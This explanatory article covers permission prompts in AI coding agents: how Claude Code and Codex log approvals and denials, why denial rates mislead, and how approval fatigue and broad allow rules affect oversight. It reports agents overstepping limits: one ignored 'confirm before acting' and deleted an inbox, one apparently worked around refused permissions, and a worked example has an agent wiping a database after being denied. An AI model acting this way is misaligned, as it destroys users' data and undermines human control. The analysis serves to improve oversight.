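# Denied actions and approval fatigue in AI agents that ask permission

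## What happens when an agent asks for permission, and what is recorded?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a project's files and run commands, often on the user's own computer. A wrong command can delete work or publish a password, so the agent's software can pause an action and ask the user for permission. This request is called an approval prompt, and a refusal is called a denial.

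Agent developers count denials because a denial looks like direct evidence of a mistake, since a person saw what the agent was about to do and refused. How strong that evidence is depends on the steps between the model proposing an action and the log recording a denial.

### One command, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a JavaScript project, and the model's next step is to run the project's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here Bash, the command shell) and gives the command, `npm test`. The software around the model receives the request and determines how to handle it.

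Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are scripts that a customer installs to inspect a call before it runs. A hook can refuse the call, but according to Anthropic, a hook's approval does not skip the deny and ask rules. Claude Code then compares the call with its stored rules. Deny rules block the call, ask rules force a prompt, and allow rules let it run without one. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even though an allow rule names exactly that command. If a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code hides the tool from the model, so there is no call to refuse.

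If no rule matches `npm test`, the session's permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It doesn't ask before reading files in the project folder or running a built-in list of harmless commands, such as `ls` and `grep`. Sessions used to start in Manual mode usually, but Anthropic says that since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Users who want to review actions themselves generally have to choose Manual.

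The prompt for the test run shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question about whether to proceed. If the user says yes, Claude Code runs the command and returns its output to the model, which picks its next action.

### The possible answers

Choosing "Yes" approves the command for one run. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves an allow rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule applies to every later session there. The star matches any text, so the rule covers `npm test` with any arguments. For file edits, the equivalent option lasts only until the session ends. Some prompts also offer an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode.

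A user can answer "No" with or without a comment. Pressing Tab on the "No" option lets the user type one, for instance that the tests need a different database. Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason for the denial, and the model continues working. A "No" without a comment stops the turn (the agent's run of work since the user's last message), at least when the prompt comes from the main conversation rather than a helper agent. Pressing Esc dismisses the prompt without answering it.

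A third-party guide by Mintlify lists five possible answers to a permission request in Codex: accept once, accept for the session, accept and add a lasting rule, decline, and cancel the turn. After a decline, the model receives an error and may try another way. To stop the work, the user has to choose "cancel" instead. If that description is right, a plain "no" ends the work in Claude Code but lets it continue in Codex, where the next attempt can lead to another prompt and another denial. Raw denial counts from the two products would then differ even for a user with the same opinion of the same agent.

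### Settings that answer in advance

Several arrangements reduce the number of questions or remove them.

Choosing "don't ask again" saves an allow rule, which users and administrators can also write by hand. Claude Code splits compound commands before matching them against rules, so a rule for `npm test *` does not let `npm test && rm -rf build` run without a prompt. But matching is still based on a command's text and takes little account of what the command does. For example, `devbox run` starts other commands inside a prepared environment, and Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *` also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder.

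A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files and network an agent can reach. The operating system enforces it while a command runs, regardless of who approved the command. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* treats it as a second layer of protection alongside permission rules, useful when hostile text in a web page or file has steered the model into a bad request. In Codex, the sandbox also determines when the user is asked for permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard preset in which Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before editing files outside the folder or using the network. Our `npm test` command would therefore normally run without a prompt in Codex, but it would raise one in Claude Code's Manual mode.

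In plan approval, the user accepts or rejects a proposed course of work as a whole before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model explores the project and writes a plan. The user then approves it and lets auto mode take over, approves it but keeps reviewing each edit, or sends it back with changes. This choice also determines how many permission prompts follow.

In bypass mode, the agent runs actions without asking, with a few safeguards. Deny rules still block actions, and deleting the home directory still normally raises a prompt. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments such as containers. Codex has two separate settings for this. One turns off permission prompts but keeps the sandbox, and the other, which OpenAI marks as not recommended, turns off both.

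### Asking the model to ask

Users can also tell an agent to check with them. The result looks the same as long as the model complies, but no software enforces the request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yan concludes that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a human may step in too late once the agent is running.

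An instruction such as "Confirm before acting" is text that the model reads with the rest of its input, and its next output may or may not follow it. An ask rule is a condition in the surrounding program, which holds the call back whatever the model has written. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, saying that the software enforces permission rules, whereas a user's instructions shape only what the model attempts.

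Both situations occur in Claude Code's plan mode, which normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In an interactive terminal session started with bypass mode available, plan mode does not block edits. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit, the edit runs.

Yan's reading of the inbox case implies that no software gate enforced the instruction. If so, the researcher never had a permission prompt to refuse. Her attempts to stop the agent were ordinary messages, so a log of permission decisions from such a session would contain no denials, however many emails the agent deleted.

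### The record left behind

Both products can export their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements from a program to a monitoring system. The customer switches this on and chooses where the data goes. Anthropic's *Monitoring* defines a `tool_decision` event, which Claude Code logs whenever it settles a permission question, including the many that no human sees. The event's `decision` field is either `accept` or `reject`, and its `source` field records where the decision came from.

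Here are three such records from one imagined session. The field names are the documented ones; the values are made up.

| Field | A rule's approval | A user's approval | A denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tool_name` | Bash | Bash | Bash |
| `tool_use_id` | call-41 | call-42 | call-57 |
| `decision` | accept | accept | reject |
| `source` | config | user_temporary | user_reject |
| `full_command`, inside `tool_parameters` | `npm test` | `npm install` | `git push --force` |

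The user had earlier told Claude Code not to ask again about `npm test`, so call 41 ran without anyone reviewing it. Its `decision` value is the same as that of call 42, which a person approved. Only the `source` field, which has six possible values, distinguishes the two calls.

| `source` | `decision` | What happened in an interactive session |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | either | Settings, the permission mode or an earlier grant decided, with no prompt |
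| `hook` | either | A customer's script decided |
| `user_permanent` | accept | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" |
| `user_temporary` | accept | The user chose "Yes", or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session |
| `user_reject` | reject | The user chose "No" |
| `user_abort` | reject | The user dismissed the prompt without answering |

The two "yes" values are recorded only when the user makes the choice. Later calls allowed by that choice are recorded as `config`. A single `user_temporary` record can therefore mean that the user approved one command or allowed an afternoon of unreviewed file edits.

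`config` is the broadest of the six. It covers personal allow and deny rules, project settings, company policy, the permission mode, and tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe. The event does not show which of these applied. `config` also covers failures, such as a prompt request that breaks off before anyone can answer. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged those failures as `user_reject`, so some `user_reject` denials in older logs did not come from a user.

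The recorded values also change meaning outside interactive use. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script or through Anthropic's software development kit, calls that match a saved deny rule in personal settings are recorded as `user_reject`, and calls that match a saved allow rule are recorded as `user_permanent`. These values reflect a decision the person made when saving the rule, perhaps months earlier. An analyst who wants to study live human answers has to separate these runs from interactive sessions first.

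A small calculation shows what goes wrong when someone ignores `source`. Take a log of 200 decisions:

- 180 accepts from `config`, mostly file reads and commands that matched a rule
- 14 accepts by the user
- 3 records of `user_reject`
- 1 record of `user_abort`
- 2 rejects from `config`, where a deny rule blocked the call

Rejects made up 6 of the 200 decisions, or 3%. But the user saw only 18 prompts and denied 3 of them, or 17%. The second figure is the useful denial rate, denials divided by approval prompts shown. Reading another 200 files in the same session would have halved the first figure without changing the second. The 3% also includes two refusals that came from a settings file. These may still be evidence about the agent, which did attempt a blocked command, but they are not a person's judgement of that attempt. The dismissed prompt can be counted or left out. Claude Code records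 it as `reject`, but a user may press Esc for reasons unrelated to the command. Counting it would raise the 17% to 22%.

The event omits some details an analyst would want, or hides them by default. Unless the customer turns on an extra setting for tool details, the record of a denied shell command includes the tool's name, Bash, but not the command. No documented field holds the comment a user may attach to a "No", which is the most informative part of a denial. Claude Code also logs a `tool_result` event after each finished action, but not after a rejected call, so a dashboard built only on results would show no denials. The optional tracing feature, still in beta, measures how long each call waited for a permission decision, and a `permission_mode_changed` event records when a user leaves Manual mode, after which Claude Code mostly stops asking for permission.

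Codex has a close counterpart, an event named `codex.tool_decision`. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of mid-2026, says this event records whether an action was approved or denied, and whether that decision came from configuration or from the user. A `codex.tool_result` event adds the duration, success and a snippet of the output. Log export is off by default, so a company that never sets it up has no such record in its own monitoring systems.

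OpenAI (2026) describes two uses for these logs in a post on how it runs Codex internally. When a security alert flags something odd on an employee's machine, a triage agent reads the original request, the approval decisions and the results to help work out whether the behaviour was expected. OpenAI also tracks how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, to find settings that need tuning. A refusal may therefore reflect a problem with the settings rather than a mistake by the agent.

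## What does a denial say about the agent?

The case for blaming the agent is much stronger when the refusal comes from a person rather than a settings file. The user answers before the action runs, so the objection is recorded within seconds, whereas a bug in the finished code may take weeks to surface. The answer also concerns a single action. If the user instead gives a whole session a poor rating, the developer has to guess which of perhaps eighty steps went wrong. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *DRACULA* about AI research assistants, for which most feedback scores only the final report.

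The person answering a permission request usually set the task, and may know things that no outside grader would, such as that another team uses the same test server. Collecting the answers takes no extra effort, because the product has to ask anyway.

There is some evidence that refusals carry information about the quality of an agent's suggestions. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe software that suggests the next step to customer-support staff, who accept it or do something else. They trained a second model on those responses to predict which suggestions staff would accept. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in one number, was 74.0, against 71.0 for a method that relied on the first model's own confidence. The gain is modest, but the refusals did add information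 that the first model's confidence lacked.

### Reasons for saying no

People also refuse actions that have nothing wrong with them. The examples below are invented, and the last column assumes the agent knew only what the user had told it.

| Why the user says no | Example | Is it a failure of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The action is wrong | It deletes the source folder instead of the build folder | Yes |
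| The action is unneeded | It reinstalls every package to fix a typo | Yes, usually a cheap one |
| The action is too risky | It tests a change on the live database | Yes, if a safer way was open |
| The action is outside the task | Asked to fix a test, it rewrites the README | Yes, this is overreach |
| The user prefers to do it personally | It offers to publish the release | No |
| The user cannot tell what the command does | It proposes a long chain of shell commands | Perhaps, for explaining it badly |
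| The user has changed the plan | The feature is no longer wanted | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. An agent that offers to publish a release has done nothing wrong the first time, unless the project's instructions already say that only the user publishes. Risk is harder to judge because some tasks are unavoidably risky. A user who asks an agent to clear old backups and then denies every deletion may be nervous.

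A user's change of plan is easy to mistake for criticism of the agent. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewarding coding agents for good work, includes rules for labelling users' reactions. In one example, a user asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead. Under the rules, that message counts as neutral because the agent had carried out the original request.

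People also step in when they are unsure what the agent is doing. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, but in only 9% of shorter ones. One participant disliked edits that they couldn't track. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong, so not all of the gap can be attributed to confusion.

The customer-support study has the most direct count of how common each reason is, though for suggestions rather than permission prompts. Borovkov and colleagues sorted 9,370 rejected suggestions from four days of use into seven groups, according to what the model suggested and what the employee did instead. Annotators read 100 cases from each group, and the team scaled the results up to the whole set. They attributed 43.2% of the rejections to model error and 6.9% to limits of the environment, such as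 a customer sending a photo that the model could not see. Another 12.7% fitted no stable category. In the remaining 37.2%, the suggestion was acceptable, but the employee softened the wording, made an optional check first, or followed a different but equally valid procedure.

Not all of the 43.2% is due to bad judgement by the model. The team estimates that faults in how the software assembled or shortened the model's input could explain up to about 26% of rejections. These faults are still product failures, but retraining the model would not fix them.

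The 37.2% probably overstates the share of harmless refusals among coding agents' prompts. Staff accepted only about half of the suggested chat messages, against 87% of the suggested button clicks, and people have preferences about the tone of a message that they don't have about `npm install`. Still, when the team trained the suggesting model to prefer each employee's correction over the suggestion it had replaced, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0% or lower, depending on the method. The team partly blames rejections of acceptable suggestions.

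A comparable breakdown does exist for interruptions, where a user stops a coding agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Users had received enough help in 7% of cases, wanted to take the next step themselves in 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%, so the reason implies no fault in the agent in at least 19% of interruptions. The 32% includes both real mistakes by the agent and facts the user had never supplied. These figures depend on a model's reading of each session, and interrupting a running agent is different from answering a permission prompt.

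The same person can also give opposite answers to the same proposal. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, 19 computer scientists chose which of several proposed steps a research assistant should take, and gave reasons. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier questions. Their new choices predicted the old ones with an F1 score of 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. One researcher first wanted the report to open with definitions because they suited its audience, but later rejected that step because the researcher already knew them. Leaving a box unticked is milder than denying a command, but the proposal was the same both times.

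### What practitioners say they refuse

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents about permission prompts between June and August 2026. Half worked in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. Twelve used Claude Code, and fourteen used an AI assistant daily. The team then turned recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission and skipped the questions on it, so the figures below cover the other 107.

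| Attitude to a request | Feature of the request | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deletes files | 69.2% |
| | Does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
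| | Root or `sudo` (administrator) access | 56.1% |
| | Deletes files | 23.4% |

Only one of the reasons for refusing, a poor fit with the task, is clearly a complaint about the agent's conduct. The others are objections to kinds of action, and people may hold to them however good the agent's reasons are. For example, installing a system package often requires `sudo`, so an agent can propose the right command and still be refused by more than half of these respondents.

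A user may deny an action and then carry it out personally. In the interviews, one participant answers deletion requests by asking the agent "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the files personally. Another would be extremely careful about installing drivers and would probably make the change by hand.

A considered denial is better evidence than a reflexive one, so it also matters how carefully people read the prompts. Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The answers overlap, so a person may read some requests and skim others. In response to another question, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most said they look more closely at certain requests: 76.6% at writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests.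 If these answers are accurate, denials will be concentrated among the kinds of action that people check closely, and an unwanted but harmless-looking command is more likely to be approved.

Salerno and colleagues had no interaction logs to check these self-reports against, and they suspect that the 33.6% who admitted to growing careless is an underestimate. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A controlled test of attention avoids the problems of self-reporting by observing what people approve.

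Respondents also reported which requests they are less likely to grant. They were not asked why they had denied a particular prompt, so the 67.3% is not the share of denials caused by a poor fit with the task. For example, someone may have a firm rule against `sudo` but never receive a request for it.

The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, social media such as Reddit and LinkedIn, and participants who passed the survey on. People with strong views on permissions were probably more likely to respond. The survey collected too little background to compare users of different products or levels of seniority. Even in a random sample of 107, figures near 67% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The difference between deletion and poor fit is two people. The survey does support the conclusion that large groups of practitioners refuse some requests because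 of the category those requests fall into.

### Refusing an action and refusing an approach

Another survey suggests that many objections are to the direction of the agent's work rather than to the command on the screen. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent works. Of these, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than requested. Fewer intervened because the agent was about to change files it should leave alone (35%) or run a risky command (34%). This sample was not random either, and "intervening" covers more than denying prompts. But if developers mostly object to the direction of the work, an approval prompt is an awkward place to raise the objection,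 since it offers them one command to accept or refuse.

One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests while debugging with Codex in a mode where the agent was supposed to ask first. After a while the requests stopped but the work continued, and the interviewee concluded that the agent had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". Salerno and colleagues caution that an agent that continues after a refusal may have found a legitimate alternative. Without a log, the interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the boundary.

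Looking for another route after a denial is normal behaviour, and often what the user wants. If an agent can't read a confidential file, it should try to finish the work without it. But a plain "no" refuses one tool call without giving a reason. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a passwords file with forbidding any action that requires the password. Under the first rule, the agent could still run a deployment script that reads the file. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded coding sessions, makes a related distinction between users who correct an agent's approach and users who reject its work.

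Suppose some tests fail because of old records in the developer's local database. The model proposes `npm run db:reset`, which empties it. The developer needs those records and says no. From there, the session could go three ways, each with nine other prompts that the developer approves:

- The model still has failing tests to fix, so it proposes `dropdb dev`, and then a script that deletes the rows. The developer denies both. The log shows 3 denials in 12 prompts, or 25%, for a single objection.
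- The developer attaches a comment to the first "no": keep the data in this database. The model follows it and changes the tests instead. The log shows 1 denial in 10 prompts, or 10%.
- The model adds a line to the tests' setup file that empties the database. The developer has already allowed file edits for the session, and a saved allow rule covers `npm test`. No further prompt appears, and the records are gone. The log again shows 1 denial in 10 prompts.

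The denial rate alone makes the session that lost the data look as good as the one that went well, and better than the one in which the developer stopped every attempt. Agents can also repeat attempts when software blocks them. In tests of an automatic guardrail, *LEANGUARD* (2026) counted 271 blocked calls by one small model, but only 141 distinct actions.

Whether the extra attempts are separate failures depends on what the model could have inferred from the denial. A bare "no" to `npm run db:reset` might mean only that the developer disliked that script. If the developer also commented that the data should be kept, trying `dropdb dev` would be a much more serious mistake than the original proposal, because the developer had ruled out the result as well as the command.

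### Three denials with the same record

Call 57 in the earlier table of log records was a denied `git push --force`. This command replaces the shared copy of a branch with the user's version, discarding any commits that exist only in the shared copy. Three quite different sessions could have produced that record.

In the first, the developer asked the agent to fix a failing test. The agent fixed it, tried to publish the change, and found that a colleague had pushed new work to the same branch. It then proposed the forced push. This was overreach because the developer had not asked it to publish anything, and it was dangerous because the push would have erased the colleague's commits.

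In the second case, the developer asked the agent to combine six untidy commits on a private branch into one and publish the result. Because the branch's history had changed, an ordinary push would fail, and a forced push was the right next step. The developer always does forced pushes by hand, so she denied the agent's request and ran the same command in her own terminal, where the agent's log did not record it.

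In the third case, the request was the same and the agent again proposed the right command. While the prompt was on the screen, a colleague messaged the developer that he had just added a commit to the branch, so she denied it. She would have approved the command a minute earlier, and the agent had no way of knowing about the message.

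## Why can the denial rate change when the agent has not?

Companies that sell agents can measure the denial rate over a very large number of sessions, which averages out differences between individual sessions. Averaging doesn't remove distortions that push many users in the same direction. When people get used to the prompts, save allow rules or leave Manual mode, the denial rate changes even if the agent proposes exactly the same actions as before.

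### Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. If users denied every prompt they did not accept, the denial rate fell from 7% to 3% in about five months.

The denial rate could have fallen because the agent improved. Anthropic released new models between the two posts, including Claude Opus 5, and they may well propose fewer bad commands. Anthropic instead takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, although it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Both posts use their figure to argue for auto mode, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the weakness of manual review.

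Neither post explains how Anthropic counted. They give no dates or user groups for the two figures, and they don't say how prompts dismissed with Esc are treated. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, approve 930, deny 30 and dismiss 40. They have approved 93% of the prompts shown, but about 97% of the 960 they answered. Changing the counting method in this way would be enough to produce the whole difference between the two figures, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did so.

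The way Claude Code logs refusals also changed. Version 2.1.216 stopped recording interrupted permission prompts as refusals by the user. This fix came after 17 July 2026, when the latest version was 2.1.205. If Anthropic drew its figures from these logs, the fix could have lowered the denial rate in the last weeks before the August post.

The August post also compares two kinds of question. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably true. Other differences between the questions would widen the gap even if users paid equal attention to both:

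- The refusal at the end of plan mode reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the model what to change. Many people who choose it probably like most of the plan.
- One task can produce several refusals. If users eventually approve every plan, and each revision counts as a new plan, a 39% rejection rate works out at about 0.64 rejections per approved plan.
- Someone who enters plan mode has usually asked to review the approach before any work starts. Command prompts reach everyone in Manual mode.
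- A user who has corrected the plan has less left to object to when the commands arrive, so plan approval may itself lower the 3%.

The gap is also consistent with Wu and colleagues' survey, in which developers intervened more often over the direction of the work than over risky commands.

### A formula for the denial rate

The effects of attention and of the mix of prompts are easier to separate with a formula. Sort the prompts into kinds of action, such as running tests, deleting files or publishing code, and call each kind k. Three quantities describe each kind:

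- w is the number of prompts of that kind that users see.
- a is the share of those prompts that users judge, meaning that they consider the action before they answer.
- d is the share that users would deny if they judged them.

If users approve everything they don't judge, they deny w × a × d prompts of each kind. Adding up the kinds and dividing by all the prompts gives the rate:

denial rate = Σ (wₖ × aₖ × dₖ) ÷ Σ wₖ

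Σ means "add up over every kind of action". Because d measures the user's verdict, it includes refusals unrelated to the agent's conduct, such as those caused by a change of plan. It reflects the quality of the agent's proposals better than the denial rate does, but it is not a pure error rate.

Logs contain w and the number of denials, so an analyst can calculate only the product of a and d. A denial rate of 2% for one kind of action could come from users who judge every prompt and deny 2% of them, or from users who judge one prompt in ten and deny 20% of those. Telling these cases apart requires separate evidence about attention.

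Suppose an agent has only one kind of action. Over some period its proposals get worse, and d doubles from 4% to 8%. Its users meanwhile grow used to the prompts, and their attention, a, falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts the users judge | 500 | 200 |
| Actions they would deny on judging | 40 | 80 |
| Actions they do deny | 20 | 16 |
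| Unwanted actions they approve | 20 | 64 |
| Denial rate | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The denial rate has fallen by a fifth, although the agent proposes twice as many unwanted actions as before and users approve more than three times as many. The rate would have risen only if users had still judged more than a quarter of the prompts. The drop in attention in this example is invented, but experiments have found that people catch less as prompts accumulate.

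In the second case, the mix of prompts changes while the user's attention and the agent stay the same. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands and the user judges all of them. Eighty are routine, and the user would deny 1% of those. The other 20 are unusual, and the user would deny 10% of those. The expected number of denials is 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8, so the expected denial rate is 2.8%. The user then saves allow rules, which remove one group of prompts or the other.

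| Prompts that remain | Number | Expected denials | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 100 | 2.8 | 2.8% |
| Unusual only, because rules allow the routine ones | 20 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Routine only, because rules allow the unusual ones | 80 | 0.8 | 1% |

The agent and its 100 commands are the same in each row, but the denial rate can more than triple or fall by almost two-thirds. The number of denials falls in both cases, so a developer who tracked the raw count would see an apparent improvement.

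Measuring the denial rate separately for each kind of action avoids part of this problem. In the example, the rate stays at 1% for routine commands and 10% for unusual ones for as long as the user sees them. But once a rule covers every action of one kind, that kind has no denial rate, and the developer can't tell whether the user would have refused the next one.

The formula shows that little can be concluded from the fall from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two posts. Suppose that in March users judged half of their prompts. Of the prompts they judged, 70% were routine, with d at 2%, and 30% were unusual, with d at 42%. Users would then have denied 14% of the prompts they judged, or 7% of all prompts. These inputs are invented to match the published rate. Any one of the following three changes would bring the rate down to 3%.

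| What changed | Before | After | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made better proposals | Average d of 14% | Average d of 6% | 7% to 3% |
| Users judged fewer prompts | a = 0.5 | a = 0.21 | 7% to 3% |
| Fewer of the prompts were unusual | 30% unusual | 10% unusual | 7% to 3% |

All three could have happened together, and some could have offset each other's effect on the denial rate. For example, users may have paid more attention while the agent improved, or less attention while it got worse.

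### How many prompts have people switched off?

The mix of prompts could have changed as more users created allow rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If that pace held from March to August, the share rose by nearly 20 points between the dates of the two approval figures.

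Many of these rules are very broad. An interpreter is a program, such as Python or Node, that runs whatever script it receives, so a rule like `Bash(python:*)` lets an agent do almost anything it can write a script for. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules of this kind. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or of the 49.5% who created a rule.

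| If the 5% and 43% are shares of | Any shell command, share of all users | Interpreter rule, share of all users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active users | 5% | 43% | 48% |
| Users with a manual rule | 2.5% | 21.3% | 23.8% |

On the first reading, 97% of the people who created a rule created a very broad one (48% out of 49.5%), compared with about half on the second. The sentence reads more naturally the first way.

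An outside count gives some support to the second. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public code repositories and found that 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any Node command and 2.6% allowed launching a new shell. Some files contain more than one of these rules, so the share with at least one is between 14.5% and 31.5%, which is well below half and far below 97%.

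However, UpGuard counted settings files, while Anthropic counted users. A developer with ten projects may have ten settings files and a broad rule in only one of them. That developer counts as one user with a broad rule but adds nine files without one. UpGuard also published in January, five months before Anthropic's figures, and its files include rules that users saved by clicking "don't ask again" as well as rules they wrote by hand. Its sample is unusual too, since developers normally keep this file out of the repositories they share. The safest summary is that roughly a quarter to a half of active command-line users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

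Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The 62% includes anyone who clicked the option even once, perhaps for `npm test`, so it is a poor measure of how many prompts disappeared. The 25% is more useful because sessions that start in bypass mode contribute almost nothing to the denial rate unless the user switches to another mode. These may include some of the longest and most ambitious sessions.

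### Which prompts do the rules remove?

Whether allow rules raise or lower the rate depends on which commands they cover. UpGuard's files contain rules for both harmless and consequential commands.

| Rule allows any use of | Share of 18,470 files | What the command does |
|---|---|---|
| `git add` | 32.6% | Marks changes for the next commit |
| `find` | 29.0% | Searches for files, and can also delete them or run programs |
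| `git commit` | 24.5% | Records changes in the local history |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Deletes files |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Sends data to or fetches it from a web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Sends commits to a shared copy |

A rule allowing `git add` removes prompts that people would nearly always approve. Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were reluctant to allow deletion, but UpGuard found that more than a fifth of files allow `rm` with any arguments. Those rules remove prompts from one of the categories that people say they check most closely.

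People who save `rm` rules probably don't worry much about deletion, though. A user tends to save a rule after approving similar commands several times, so d is likely to be low for that user. Likewise, people who switch to bypass mode were probably refusing fewer prompts than people who keep prompts on. If so, as rules and bypass mode spread, the remaining prompts and users should have been those with the highest chance of a refusal. The denial rate should therefore have risen, but it fell in Anthropic's figures.

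This is some evidence that the mix of prompts was not the main cause of the fall, but it doesn't show that the agent improved. The remaining users may have stopped judging the prompts, or the counting may have changed. Irritation also complicates this evidence, because someone who has refused the same request five times may save a broad allow rule to stop the questions, and the rule then removes the prompts that were producing denials.

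The denial rate can also change because people give the agent different tasks. Anthropic found that over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people used it more to deploy and run code, analyse data and write documents. Deploying software is riskier than investigating a bug, so a cautious user might deny more actions. The overall denial rate could then rise even if the agent handled each kind of task as well as before.

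People are also less involved in harder tasks. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic looked at calls made through its public interface for developers, which other companies use to build their own agents. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The estimates come from Claude's reading of each call, and Anthropic says Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Involvement also includes more than answering prompts. But if the pattern holds for permission prompts, denial rates describe an agent's easier work better than its harder work.

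### What an allow rule records

An allow rule stores a person's earlier decision about one command or a family of commands. Suppose a developer approves `python manage.py test` in March and adds a rule for `python *` to avoid further prompts. In June, the agent writes and runs a script called `cleanup.py`. The rule matches, so the script runs without a prompt and deletes several months of results.

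The developer approved a test run in March and has never seen the script that the June command runs, yet the log records an `accept` for that command, with the source `config`. If an analyst counts commands like this as approvals, the approval rate rises with every further Python command, although the developer made only one decision. After 400 such commands, the analyst would count 401 approvals.

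The rule shows that in March the developer was willing to let the agent run Python without asking, at least in that project. It doesn't show why, and the reason might have been confidence in the agent or annoyance at the prompts. It also doesn't show which uses the developer had in mind. Someone thinking of test runs may never have considered scripts that the agent writes for itself.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code may save up to five separate rules when a user chooses "don't ask again" for a chain of commands. These rules stay until somebody removes them, so UpGuard recommends periodic reviews.

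Standing answers are also nearly all approvals. UpGuard found deny rules in only 1.1% of its files. Developers mostly refuse a single instance and see the question again next time, whereas an approval can cover every later instance, so permanent approvals accumulate over a long project. An analyst who mixes stored and live answers would therefore see the share of refusals shrink even if the developer's opinion of the agent never changed.

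Anthropic does not assume that users with the broadest rules have considered each command those rules allow. It says many users create such rules for convenience in manual mode. When a session enters auto mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code sets aside rules that allow any shell command or a whole interpreter, so that the reviewing model sees those commands. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode.

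### Experienced users prompt less and interrupt more

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In the February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent while it was working in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it run and intervene when something goes wrong.

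An interruption doesn't count toward the denial rate because it isn't an answer to a prompt. For example, a developer might object to one command in every 50. In Manual mode, that produces one denial in 50 prompts, or 2%. If the same developer starts approving everything automatically, they object by interrupting the agent instead, and the session contains no prompts or denials. The denial rate no longer measures their objections, even though their opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

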